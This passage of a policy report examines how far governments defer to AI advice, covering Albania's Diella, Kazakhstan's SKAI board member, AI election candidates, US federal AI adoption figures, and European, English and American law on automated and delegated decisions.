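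The pressure on ministers is easier to document. For two years, the prime minister will judge them partly on how quickly they adopt agentic AI and how well they master it. A minister who keeps her department's existing procedures because she thinks they work better therefore risks her position. Like Hegseth's instructions to the American armed forces, this policy rewards using AI without requiring anyone to follow its advice. Still, if officials have to show that their AI systems are succeeding, they may hesitate to override them often.

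None of this pressure comes from voters, lenders or an enemy. The UAE's ambition to lead the world suggests some rivalry with other governments, perhaps for investment and prestige, but no other government has punished it for being slow. The prime minister could drop the targets as easily as he set them.

### Albania's minister and Kazakhstan's board member

Albania made the boldest promise. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on a government services website. According to a Reuters report in the Express Tribune (2025), it would award all public contracts with private companies and make them "100% free of corruption". This would have been close to complete deference, since no official would have chosen the winner.

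Opposition members banged on their desks when the new government came before parliament, and the session lasted 25 minutes. They boycotted the vote, but the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025). Thirty-nine opposition members later asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister.

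A year after the appointment, Diella had apparently not awarded any contracts. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the head of Albania's procurement agency said the project was still in development and its technical specifications had only just been written. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), Rama described Diella more modestly at the United Nations that month, as an AI tool that made public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

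The Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's case in October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It found that the decrees were not general rules it could review in this way, and that the politicians had no right to bring the rest of the case. It also described Diella as a platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and was never a member of the cabinet. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court said officials remain responsible for whatever they do through AI. Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have decided the main question, since a minister must be a real person who can answer for decisions, according to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026).

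Rama won the case with a ruling that Diella is not a minister. He can keep the name and the avatar, but a person will have to take responsibility for every contract.

In October 2025 Kazakhstan's state investment fund, Samruk-Kazyna, made an AI system called SKAI an independent member of its board, and the system has voted. The fund manages about $88 billion of assets, including oil companies, uranium mines and railways. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised the project at a technology forum, according to the Kazakh news site NUR.KZ. The fund said that SKAI would reduce the influence of human factors and make its management more transparent. SKAI runs on the fund's own servers with a Kazakh language model, so it avoids the dependence on foreign chatbots that worried Kristersson's critics.

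By early January 2026, SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven items, so it had voted on between 18 and 42 items. One of the fund's managers said that SKAI, like the other members, had voted for almost everything, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026).

If SKAI always votes with the majority, its vote changes nothing. It also gave an opinion on each item, which could still have persuaded members. But they might have agreed with each other anyway, as boards often do, so the AI, rather than the board, may be the one with only nominal control.

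An association of minority shareholders asked the financial regulator whether the appointment was legal. The regulator replied that only a natural person can be a director of any joint-stock company, including a state-owned one, the Russian news agency TASS reported in January 2026. It is unclear whether SKAI has kept its vote.

The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, had said that AI would take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to the news agency Kazakhstan Today. In November 2026, security officers detained him on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Samruk-Kazyna*. On 1 December the fund had a new head, and Tokayev was calling for major reform (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*).

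In Albania, prosecutors accuse managers of the agency that built Diella, the country's AI minister, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) credits the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project with the details.

Both investigations show the limits of giving an AI one step in a process that people control. If an official writes a contract's requirements so that only one company can meet them, an AI that applies them correctly will choose that company. An AI director can judge a deal only from the documents that managers give it. Neither investigation shows that an AI gave bad advice, and there is no sign that anyone used Diella to rig a tender.

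### Candidates who promised to follow an AI

A few candidates have offered to hand decisions to an AI or share them with one, and hardly any voters have accepted.

| Candidate or party | Election | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michihito Matsuda | Mayor of Tama, Japan, April 2018 | About 4,000 votes (9%) |
| Steve Endacott, as "AI Steve" | British Parliament, Brighton Pavilion, July 2024 | 179 votes (0.3%) |
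| Victor Miller, with the chatbot VIC | Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, primary, August 2024 | 327 votes (3%) |
| Path to Rebirth | Japan's upper house, national list, July 2025 | About 525,000 votes (0.9%) |

Only Miller clearly promised to defer to an AI. He said that VIC, which he had built with ChatGPT, would make the decisions and he would carry them out. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, cut off his first version for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If he had won, a private company might have been able to switch off the system that made the mayor's decisions.

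Endacott, a businessman, instead proposed that voters talk to AI Steve online at any hour. The system would turn their ideas into policies, which a panel of local people would score. He promised to vote in Parliament for whatever a majority supported. The AI would have collected people's opinions without judging which were right, so his 179 votes are weak evidence of how many people want to be governed by an AI's judgement. Matsuda wanted AI to analyse the city's budget and residents' requests, and he benefited from having only two opponents.

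The Japanese party Path to Rebirth won its votes before it turned to AI. Its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, resigned after it failed to win a seat in the 2025 elections for the Tokyo assembly and the upper house. In September of that year Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student, won the contest to replace him and announced that an AI would lead the party, with Okumura as its assistant. The party was promising less deference to AI than the headlines suggested, because the AI would handle matters such as allocating the party's resources, and members would remain free to make their own political decisions.

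AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* calls the failure of AI candidates "probably inevitable". The vote counts only weakly support that claim, because independents and new parties usually lose badly whatever they promise, and several of these candidates were hardly known before they attracted attention with AI. A better test would be a popular politician from a large party who promised to follow an AI's recommendations on, say, road repairs.

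### Elected and unelected governments

When critics attacked Kyle, Kristersson, Lee and Burnham, they or their staff all said that AI had played a small part, such as checking a fact, offering a second opinion or commenting on a draft. None of the leaders argued that the AI's judgement was better than their own. They evidently thought that voters would dislike leaders deferring to AI, and the surveys suggest that voters do.

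Leaders in the UAE and Kazakhstan announced their AI appointments proudly. Kazakhstan holds elections, but international observers have never judged one to be free and fair. In both countries, a leader can present AI as proof of progress without worrying that a rival will call him a fraud. Criticising the government can be dangerous in both, so the absence of public criticism doesn't show that people approve.

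Albania doesn't fit this division, because Rama is an elected leader who boasted about his AI. But he did so four months after winning an election and nearly four years before the next one. Many Albanians were also angry about corruption, so he may have expected them to trust a machine more than the officials it would replace. Politicians elsewhere might find it easier to justify deferring to AI where people already distrust the humans who make the decision. The finance minister is unlikely to have this advantage unless voters think her tax officials are corrupt.

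Unelected governments can adopt AI quickly because they don't need to win a vote on it, but they won't necessarily follow its advice. A ruler who faces no election, owes little money and has powerful allies can ignore a recommendation with few consequences. He may have more freedom than anyone to override it, even as he punishes ministers who are slow to use AI. If competition between states later makes AI advice too valuable to ignore, governments like the UAE's will already have the systems in place, but so far they have adopted them by choice.

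### Uses of AI that never make the news

The public learned about these cases because a magazine requested records, a passenger took a photograph or a leader wanted attention. Journalists mostly hear about a leader's use of AI when it is embarrassing or when somebody advertises it, so the known cases are a poor sample. If fifty leaders consulted AI every week and only the four who got into trouble over it made the news, consulting AI would seem to always cause a scandal, even though it did so for only 8% of them.

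The sample also lacks the cases that matter most to the argument, in which leaders rejected an AI's advice. It is harder for a journalist to report that a minister read an AI's recommendation on heating taxes and rejected it than to photograph an aide asking ChatGPT about a speech. As long as recommendations stay private, voters and lenders can't punish anyone for overriding them, except by reacting to the results years later.

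Kyle's records suggest one way to find such cases. His department could release his questions because ChatGPT had stored them. If ministries kept each important AI recommendation with the minister's decision, researchers could request both and track what happened next. Ministers who expected such requests might stop asking an AI for advice on anything important, or ask on their own phones.

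## Administrative data: how slowly governments take up new technology

A finance minister can ask a chatbot for tax advice today, but her ministry may need years to connect an AI system to its tax records. If governments adopt AI slowly enough, they may face little pressure to follow its advice, because most officials won't be getting any. Several governments publish figures on their use of AI, but most of the figures count projects, and very few measure how much AI affects decisions.

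### What the official figures count

The most complete figures come from the United States, where most federal agencies must report their uses of AI every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. In 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses, about five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

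The list includes projects that agencies have barely started. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines the stages, and AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of the data, gives the number of uses in each:

| Stage | What it means | Uses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or buying the system | 1,479 |
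| Pilot | The agency is running a limited test | 440 |
| Deployed | Staff may use the system in their work | 1,040 |
| Retired | The agency has stopped using or developing it | 314 |
| Not stated | | 338 |

Fewer than a third of the listed uses were in regular operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1,818 "deployed or piloted", but this apparently includes the 338 uses with no stated stage.

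The growth rate is also uncertain. Brookings puts it at 69% for 2025, while Global Government Forum starts from a lower count for 2024 and gets 105%. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, which a spokeswoman attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, growth on Brookings' count would be about 50%.

The list is least informative about policy advice. OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including first drafts of briefings and summaries of long reports, so a single entry can cover thousands of officials. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit a list.

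Agencies must label a use "high-impact" if AI's output is the "principal basis" for certain important decisions. They gave 445 uses this label and decided that another 110, which they had presumed to be high-impact, did not qualify. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process. The label could miss a case of almost complete deference, because an official who approves everything an AI recommends can still say that her own review was the principal basis.

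Licence counts are even weaker evidence of how officials use AI. An OMB official said that in 2025 more than three-quarters of the largest agencies gave at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot. Those employees may use it to assess policy, to shorten emails, or not at all.

British figures are older and harder to compare. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the public bodies that answered its survey had deployed AI. *AI not widely used in government* (Horton, 2024) reported that most of these had only one or two uses, though 70% of the bodies surveyed were testing or planning some. More recently, Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reported that 63% of departments had a formal AI strategy, up from 35% in 2025, though a department can have a strategy without changing how it makes decisions.

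The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, looked at many governments in its report *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*. One chapter, *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI*, calls adoption "often piecemeal" and says the uses it studied mostly bring small improvements and productivity gains. It also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found surprisingly little evidence that AI tools in government work well.

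Firms are probably ahead of governments in adopting AI, but comparable figures are scarce. Surveys of firms often ask whether a firm uses AI at all, and almost every large government agency would answer yes. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) relies on indirect measures. Private-sector job advertisements in the United States were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and public-sector professionals said they used it less than most Americans did.

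### Why adoption takes so long

Many governments keep their records on very old computer systems. America's tax authority built its main file of individual taxpayers in the 1960s, began a major attempt to replace it around 2000, and still depended on it in 2025. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that about 28% of central government's systems were out of date. Before an AI could estimate who would lose from a tax reform, officials might have to copy millions of records into a form it could read.

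The records may be wrong or incomplete. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked an early round of the AI inventories, 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had listed things that turned out not to be AI. Even good data may be unavailable. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said privacy policy could prevent them from sharing information with other agencies, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025).

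Buying rules cause further delay. Cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers, generally need a security authorisation through the FedRAMP programme before American agencies can use them. Officials at NASA and two other agencies told GAO that waiting for this authorisation had delayed their purchases of AI. Agencies also start planning their budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. They could save time by learning from each other's purchases, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies and found that no agency systematically recorded lessons from its purchases.

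Governments also struggle to pay for people who understand the technology. The Press and Journal reported that Britain's government had 4,000 vacancies for digital and data staff in October 2022, and that auditors blamed low pay. In the United States, fewer than 3% of the technical jobs the federal government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI. Some American officials told GAO that they had trouble finding experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Without such experts, a ministry may rely on the seller's opinion of its own product.

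Secrecy slows both hiring and the use of AI. Brookings reports that hiring is particularly slow for jobs that need a security clearance. Defense Department officials told GAO that an AI model could reveal classified information by combining harmless facts from its training data. The Department of Homeland Security lets its staff use commercial generative AI only with public information, so an official there could ask a chatbot about a food tax but not about a secret negotiating position.

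Finally, officials have more to lose from a failed project than from one they never start, because governments rarely hold inquiries into decisions not to buy software. Between 2015 and 2019 Australia's government used an automated system that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. A royal commission investigated for almost a year and recommended that the authorities consider legal action against some of those involved.

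In an invented example, a project has an 80% chance of saving £10 million and a 20% chance of losing £10 million. The public can expect to gain £6 million on average. But if the manager gets one point of credit for success and ten points of blame for failure, her expected result is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2,

so she does better to leave the project alone.

Once a government has approved an AI system, the same fear of blame gives officials a reason to follow its advice, as it may have done for Kentucky's bail judges. A cautious civil service might therefore adopt AI late and then follow its advice closely.

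### How long cloud computing took

Cloud computing met many of the same obstacles. Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006. In December 2010 the Obama administration announced a "cloud first" policy and told each agency to move one service to the cloud within a year and two more within 18 months. In 2011 it set up FedRAMP, a program for approving the security of cloud services. Yet in 2014, eight years after Amazon's launch, GAO found that seven large agencies were spending only about 2% of their technology budgets on cloud services.

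But in 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency, which holds some of the most sensitive data in government, signed a cloud contract with Amazon worth about $600 million. An agency with enough money and a strong reason to move to the cloud could do it much sooner than the rest.

Chatbots have spread faster than the cloud did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about three years most large American agencies had given a chatbot to thousands of staff. They could do this without replacing their old systems, because an official can paste text into a chatbot or ask it a question. Systems that decide benefit claims or tax bills need a connection to official records, so governments are likely to adopt them more slowly, as they did the cloud.

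### Should governments catch up?

Vaintrob, who wrote *The AI Adoption Gap* for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the delay is dangerous. She argues that AI will create threats that a government without good AI may be too slow to understand. She also expects companies that use AI well to gain money and political influence, while elected institutions lose the ability to supervise them. If AI progress accelerates, a government that stays two years behind will be at a growing disadvantage.

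Vaintrob also expects slow adoption to end in a rush. After a crisis or an embarrassing failure, agencies might install powerful systems without testing them properly or training anyone to check their output. Officials would have to defer to the systems because they lacked the skill to do anything else. This is a good argument for starting early, though she supports it with reasoning about incentives rather than a comparison of early and late adopters.

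The main objection to closing the gap is that governments would come to depend on AI and the companies that sell it. A government that needs an AI company's product to pay pensions may hesitate to regulate that company, and politicians who rely on AI may not want to restrict it. Vaintrob accepts that greater reliance could weaken oversight, but argues that a government with no experts of its own is even easier for companies to influence. She therefore wants governments to hire technical staff, test systems themselves and avoid a market with only a few suppliers. These measures would help, but they depend on hiring and buying, which governments find difficult.

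In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower process. They argue that AI's effects depend less on what the best systems can do than on how fast people and organisations change to use them. Electricity took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. They also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their working hours. They expect caution and regulation to slow the use of AI in risky decisions, and people to move into jobs that involve supervising it.

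The argument that governments take up new technology slowly is probably right about a tax office, which would have to change its records, appeals and staff. It is weaker for advice given privately to a minister, who can act on it without reorganising anything.

Vaintrob also compares governments with companies, but the gap that would force governments to follow AI advice is the one between governments. A finance ministry that lags behind Google has little to fear from voters, lenders or enemies if every other finance ministry lags too. The pressure would grow if a few states pulled ahead, as the United Arab Emirates hopes to do with its two-year target.

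South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that whether the public sector uses AI "is not a choice but a matter of survival", according to Global Government Forum. His government's plans for AI included summary tables for budget requests, travel expenses and meeting minutes. A country can survive for a long time without automating these tasks, so his remark is better evidence that officials expect slow adoption to hurt governments than that it already has.

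### Uses that the figures miss

Staff often start to use AI before their employer has a plan for it. Around the time of the National Audit Office's survey, Jonathan Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, surveyed 938 people who worked in public services such as schools and hospitals. Of these, 22% actively used generative AI and 45% knew of its use in their area of work. The two surveys covered different workplaces, but they suggest that counting official projects misses a lot of AI use. Such a count would also have missed Peter Kyle's ChatGPT records and the photograph of Andy Burnham's aide.

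Other uses are approved but little publicized. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a *New Statesman* investigation, reported that an act of parliament contained text from a language model. Officials reportedly considered disclosing this when the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write laws, but decided not to. Most of Dunn's interviewees asked not to be named, so readers can't easily check the claim. Even if it is true, a minister may have decided what the law should do and left only the wording to the model, though wording can determine how a court applies a law.

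Dunn also reported that machine learning informs the Bank of England's decisions on interest rates. This is probably less dramatic than it sounds, because machine learning includes many statistical methods much older than chatbots, and central banks have used computer models for decades.

The most relevant case for the finance minister is the British government's Spending Review of June 2025, which set budgets for several years. According to Dunn, the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money. If the AI summarised long documents, officials may have reached the same decisions in less time. If it ranked the bids, a department could have lost money because of a judgement no minister made.

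The best-documented British example is Consult, a government tool that sorts the public's responses to proposed policies. Tech Policy Press reports that officials used it in a review of the water industry. The government says the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that wider use could save 75,000 days of work a year.

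Twenty-two hours comes to less than 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. They could have checked the themes against a sample, which is a reasonable way to catch common errors but may miss rare ones. Suppose the finance minister asks the public about ending the reduced tax rate on food and heating, and 50 of the 50,000 replies come from people who run medical equipment in heated rooms at home. A random sample of 500 replies would have about a 60% chance of missing them all. If the tool filed their replies under "cost of living", the minister might never hear about the danger. A tired official could make the same mistake, but a tool used for every consultation could repeat it in all of them.

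AI also makes it easier for people to send responses. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Tech Policy Press that people in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications. If a ministry receives hundreds of thousands of objections, it may need AI to read them. The volume of work would then push the government to adopt Consult, even if no voter or lender punished it for refusing.

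Outsiders can also use AI to find a government's mistakes. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that flagged a flaw in legislation on online casinos. The flaw was costing the state about €2 million a month in tax, and the prime minister, Kristen Michal, responded by encouraging parliament to consider using AI to check bills. Such cases are rare. Hardly anyone would defend an accidental loophole, whereas the finance minister could defend keeping food cheap even after an AI had shown that doing so led to job losses.

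### Which decisions inertia protects

Inertia delays deference to AI most where the AI has to work inside official systems, as in deciding benefit claims or planning military operations with secret data. The history of governments' adoption of cloud computing suggests the delay could last a decade or more in some agencies and only a few years in others. None of the obstacles is permanent, since governments can replace computers, raise salaries and change buying rules.

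The delay is much shorter for policy advice. An official writing a briefing on the food tax can ask a chatbot to compare the options using published statistics and other countries' experience. If the official adopts its recommendation without checking it and the minister trusts the official, the minister defers to the AI without knowing it. No inventory would list this as an AI decision.

It is also hard to force a minister into this kind of hidden deference, because she can't feel pressure to follow an AI if she doesn't know it contributed to her briefing. If her ministry officially adopted a system and recorded its recommendations, her opponents could find out each time she rejected one.

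## Legal texts: rules that forbid deference and rules that could demand it

When a ministry records its AI system's recommendations, both judges and opposition politicians can read them. Some laws forbid officials to leave certain decisions to a machine, so a minister who deferred to the system could lose in court. Other laws require officials to explain why they rejected good evidence, so a minister could also lose for overriding the system.

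### Europe's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the person consents, if a contract makes the decision necessary, or if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.

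The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it harder for organisations to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

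The judges ruled that producing such a score is itself a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice also held that a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract had a right to learn how her data had led to that result.

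Under the SCHUFA test, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what people do with it, regardless of who signs the letter. The Polish job-centre program that clerks almost never overruled was therefore probably making decisions. Awkwardly, if a system improves, careful officials have good reason to follow it more often, which makes its output more likely to count as a decision even though they still check it.

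The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires suppliers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the systems.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that installed a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years before the duties applied.

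### English ministers who stop deciding

English judges developed their own rules long before computers. If Parliament gives a minister a power, she or her officials must exercise it unless Parliament allows her to hand it to someone else. She also must not fetter her discretion by binding herself to a policy so rigidly that she won't consider exceptions.

The case closest to AI advice is *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The housing minister refused to let a company dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to say no unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The judge struck down the refusal, since the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that belonged to the housing minister. A minister who always accepted an AI's recommendation would be open to the same challenge.

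A finance minister could still give the AI's advice a great deal of weight. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords allowed ministers to have a firm policy as long as they would listen to anyone with something new to say. She could therefore normally follow the AI's advice, provided she would read an objection from, for example, a charity for poor pensioners and could change her mind.

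These rules cover national policy as well as individual cases. In Britain, the Treasury can issue an order changing which goods carry a reduced rate of value added tax. A court could strike down the order if the minister had left the choice to an AI. But if the minister put the same change in a bill and Parliament passed it, courts could not strike it down on this ground, even if no one had given it any thought.

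Britain has relaxed its rules on automated decisions about individuals. After leaving the EU, it kept its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version. The data protection regulator's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (ICO, 2026) gives 5 February 2026 as the date when most of the remaining changes took effect. A machine may now make most decisions alone, provided the organisation tells the person, lets them comment on and contest the result, and gives them access to a human who can intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

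A decision now counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can define what that phrase covers through regulations, which Parliament must approve. A future government could try to use this power to declare that a brief look at a screen is enough.

### American sentences and agencies

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence, though the judge had mentioned his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis couldn't examine how COMPAS worked because its maker kept the method secret. The court allowed judges to consult such scores, but not to let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the program's weaknesses.

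The Wisconsin rule looks like the SCHUFA rule, but the courts relied on different evidence. The CJEU considered how lenders generally behaved. The Wisconsin court accepted the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, although a judge who had unknowingly deferred to the score would have said the same.

The main White House guidance on federal agencies' use of AI is an April 2025 memo. It requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact systems, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memo also orders agencies to remove barriers to using AI, so an official who insists on more human review could be accused of creating a barrier.

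### Which rules reach a cabinet

Most of these rules protect a person from a machine's judgement about her, and few apply when a cabinet chooses a policy for everybody.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it cover national policy? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions about a person | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | AI built for listed high-risk uses | Not unless the system also has a listed use |
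| English rules on delegation and fettering | Powers that a statute gives to ministers | Yes, but not acts of Parliament |
| *State v. Loomis* | Criminal sentences in Wisconsin | No |
| White House memo | High-impact AI in federal agencies | Possibly, if AI is the principal basis for a decision |
| US duty to give reasons | Federal agencies' rules and orders | Yes, but not the president's own decisions |

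A higher tax on food affects millions of people, but it does not require a machine to evaluate anyone's personal data, so Article 22 does not apply. The AI Act's list of sensitive uses is broader. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Act's eight areas, including policing, migration, public benefits, and justice and democratic processes.

For the last area, the examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* are tools that help judges apply the law and systems meant to influence voters. A system that recommends a budget to a cabinet is therefore apparently not high-risk, though an app that recommends a party to a voter is. The act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where the pressure to decide quickly is strongest.

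Campaigners complain that even the protection for individuals is too limited. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the ICO's draft guidance covers "an extremely narrow area", because it applies only if no human was meaningfully involved.

Two Albanian judges would have applied a rule that ministers must be people to the AI minister Diella. Such a rule would apply to cabinet ministers, but it would not limit how much they relied on AI. Of the rules in the table, only the English rules on delegation clearly forbid a minister to defer to AI on a national policy, and the minister can avoid them by asking Parliament to pass a law.

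### When judges ask why officials ignored the evidence

American courts can strike down an agency's decision if it is arbitrary. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule that required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, arguing that carmakers would mostly fit belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court held that even if the administration was right about the belts, it should have considered requiring airbags. An agency has to examine the relevant evidence and explain how it supports the decision.

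Suppose a transport agency's AI system recommends a braking standard that would save 300 lives a year. The agency's head chooses a weaker standard and gives no reason for rejecting the advice, and a safety group sues.

The court would first ask whether the recommendation was part of the record, the material that the agency considered. The agency might try to keep its internal advice out of the record. But before making most rules, agencies must publish a draft, invite comments and answer the significant ones, so the safety group could run the same question through a commercial AI system and submit the analysis as a comment.

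In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air pollution rule while a challenge to it continued, because the EPA had probably not adequately answered one objection raised in public comments. Agencies will have many more such objections to answer now that AI can write them.

The judges would then ask why the agency had rejected the analysis. If the analysis was serious and central to the decision, an agency that gave no reason would probably lose. But it could win by giving a sensible reason, such as doubts about the data or the cost to small lorry firms. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court upheld a decision that an agency had made with incomplete evidence and held that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah, the Court told judges to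 defer substantially to agencies on what an environmental review should cover. Because courts ask whether a decision was reasonable, an agency can win even if the AI was right.

If the agency lost, the court would normally send the decision back. The head could then choose the weaker standard again with a better explanation, so the law would require her to justify rejecting the advice but wouldn't require her to follow it. The delay can still decide the result if the administration leaves office before it finishes. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the first Trump administration had not properly explained why it was ending DACA, a programme that protects people who came to the United States illegally as children. The administration had the authority to end it, but Donald Trump left office seven months later with the programme still in place.

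The pressure on an agency depends on how much worse its chances in court are if it overrides the AI. In an invented example, half of its decisions face a legal challenge. Judges strike down 10% of the challenged decisions that followed the AI and 30% of those that overrode it. Overriding then raises the risk of defeat by

0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.10,

or ten percentage points. An official might accept that for a policy she cares about, but she would hardly do so for a minor one.

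Following an AI's advice can also cause an agency to lose in court. In 2007 a federal appeals court struck down parts of a rule on lorry drivers' hours because the agency that wrote it had not let the public comment on the method behind its crash-risk model. A rule based on an AI's advice could be struck down for the same reason if the agency could not explain how the AI reached that advice.

English courts can ask similar questions. Since the *Tameside* case of 1976, ministers have had to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before deciding. *Bradley* (2008) concerned thousands of people who had lost pensions. The parliamentary ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had found that official leaflets misled them. The Court of Appeal held that the minister could reject such a finding only if he had a good reason for preferring his own view. The ombudsman's findings had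 this force because Parliament had created the office to make them. No AI adviser has that status, but Parliament could give it to one.

### The tugs without radios

A person who does not use a helpful device can be negligent even if few others use it. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed forecasts of the storm. Only one company on that coast regularly supplied radios to its tugs. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable, because a suitable radio cost little and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

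The tugs' main fault was that they could not receive advice. But Hand also had to consider what the captains would have done with a forecast, since a radio would have been useless if they could reasonably have ignored what they heard. He thought that continuing the voyage after hearing the forecasts would have been an undue risk. The case therefore supports a duty to consult a good adviser and, where the danger is plain, to act on its warning.

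Hand later expressed the underlying idea as a formula. A person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent:

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose it costs £50 of an engineer's time to ask an AI about a bridge, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that this will prevent damage of £1 million. The expected benefit is £1,000, so not asking is negligent. Now suppose the AI recommends closing the bridge, at a cost of £3 million, to remove a 10% chance of a collapse that would cost £20 million. The expected benefit is £2 million, so the engineer can reasonably refuse even if the AI has its facts right. As AI gets cheaper, the formula makes a duty to consult it very likely, but it does not make following the advice any cheaper.

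The laws of war contain a comparable duty. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are not civilians. If AI identified civilians more reliably than officers did, an army that didn't use it might break this rule. A commander could still call off an attack that the AI had approved.

Most of the scholarship on this kind of liability is about medicine. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau argued that once machines diagnose better than people, fear of lawsuits could push hospitals to rely on the machines, and doctors could lose their skills. They proposed changing the law to keep doctors involved.

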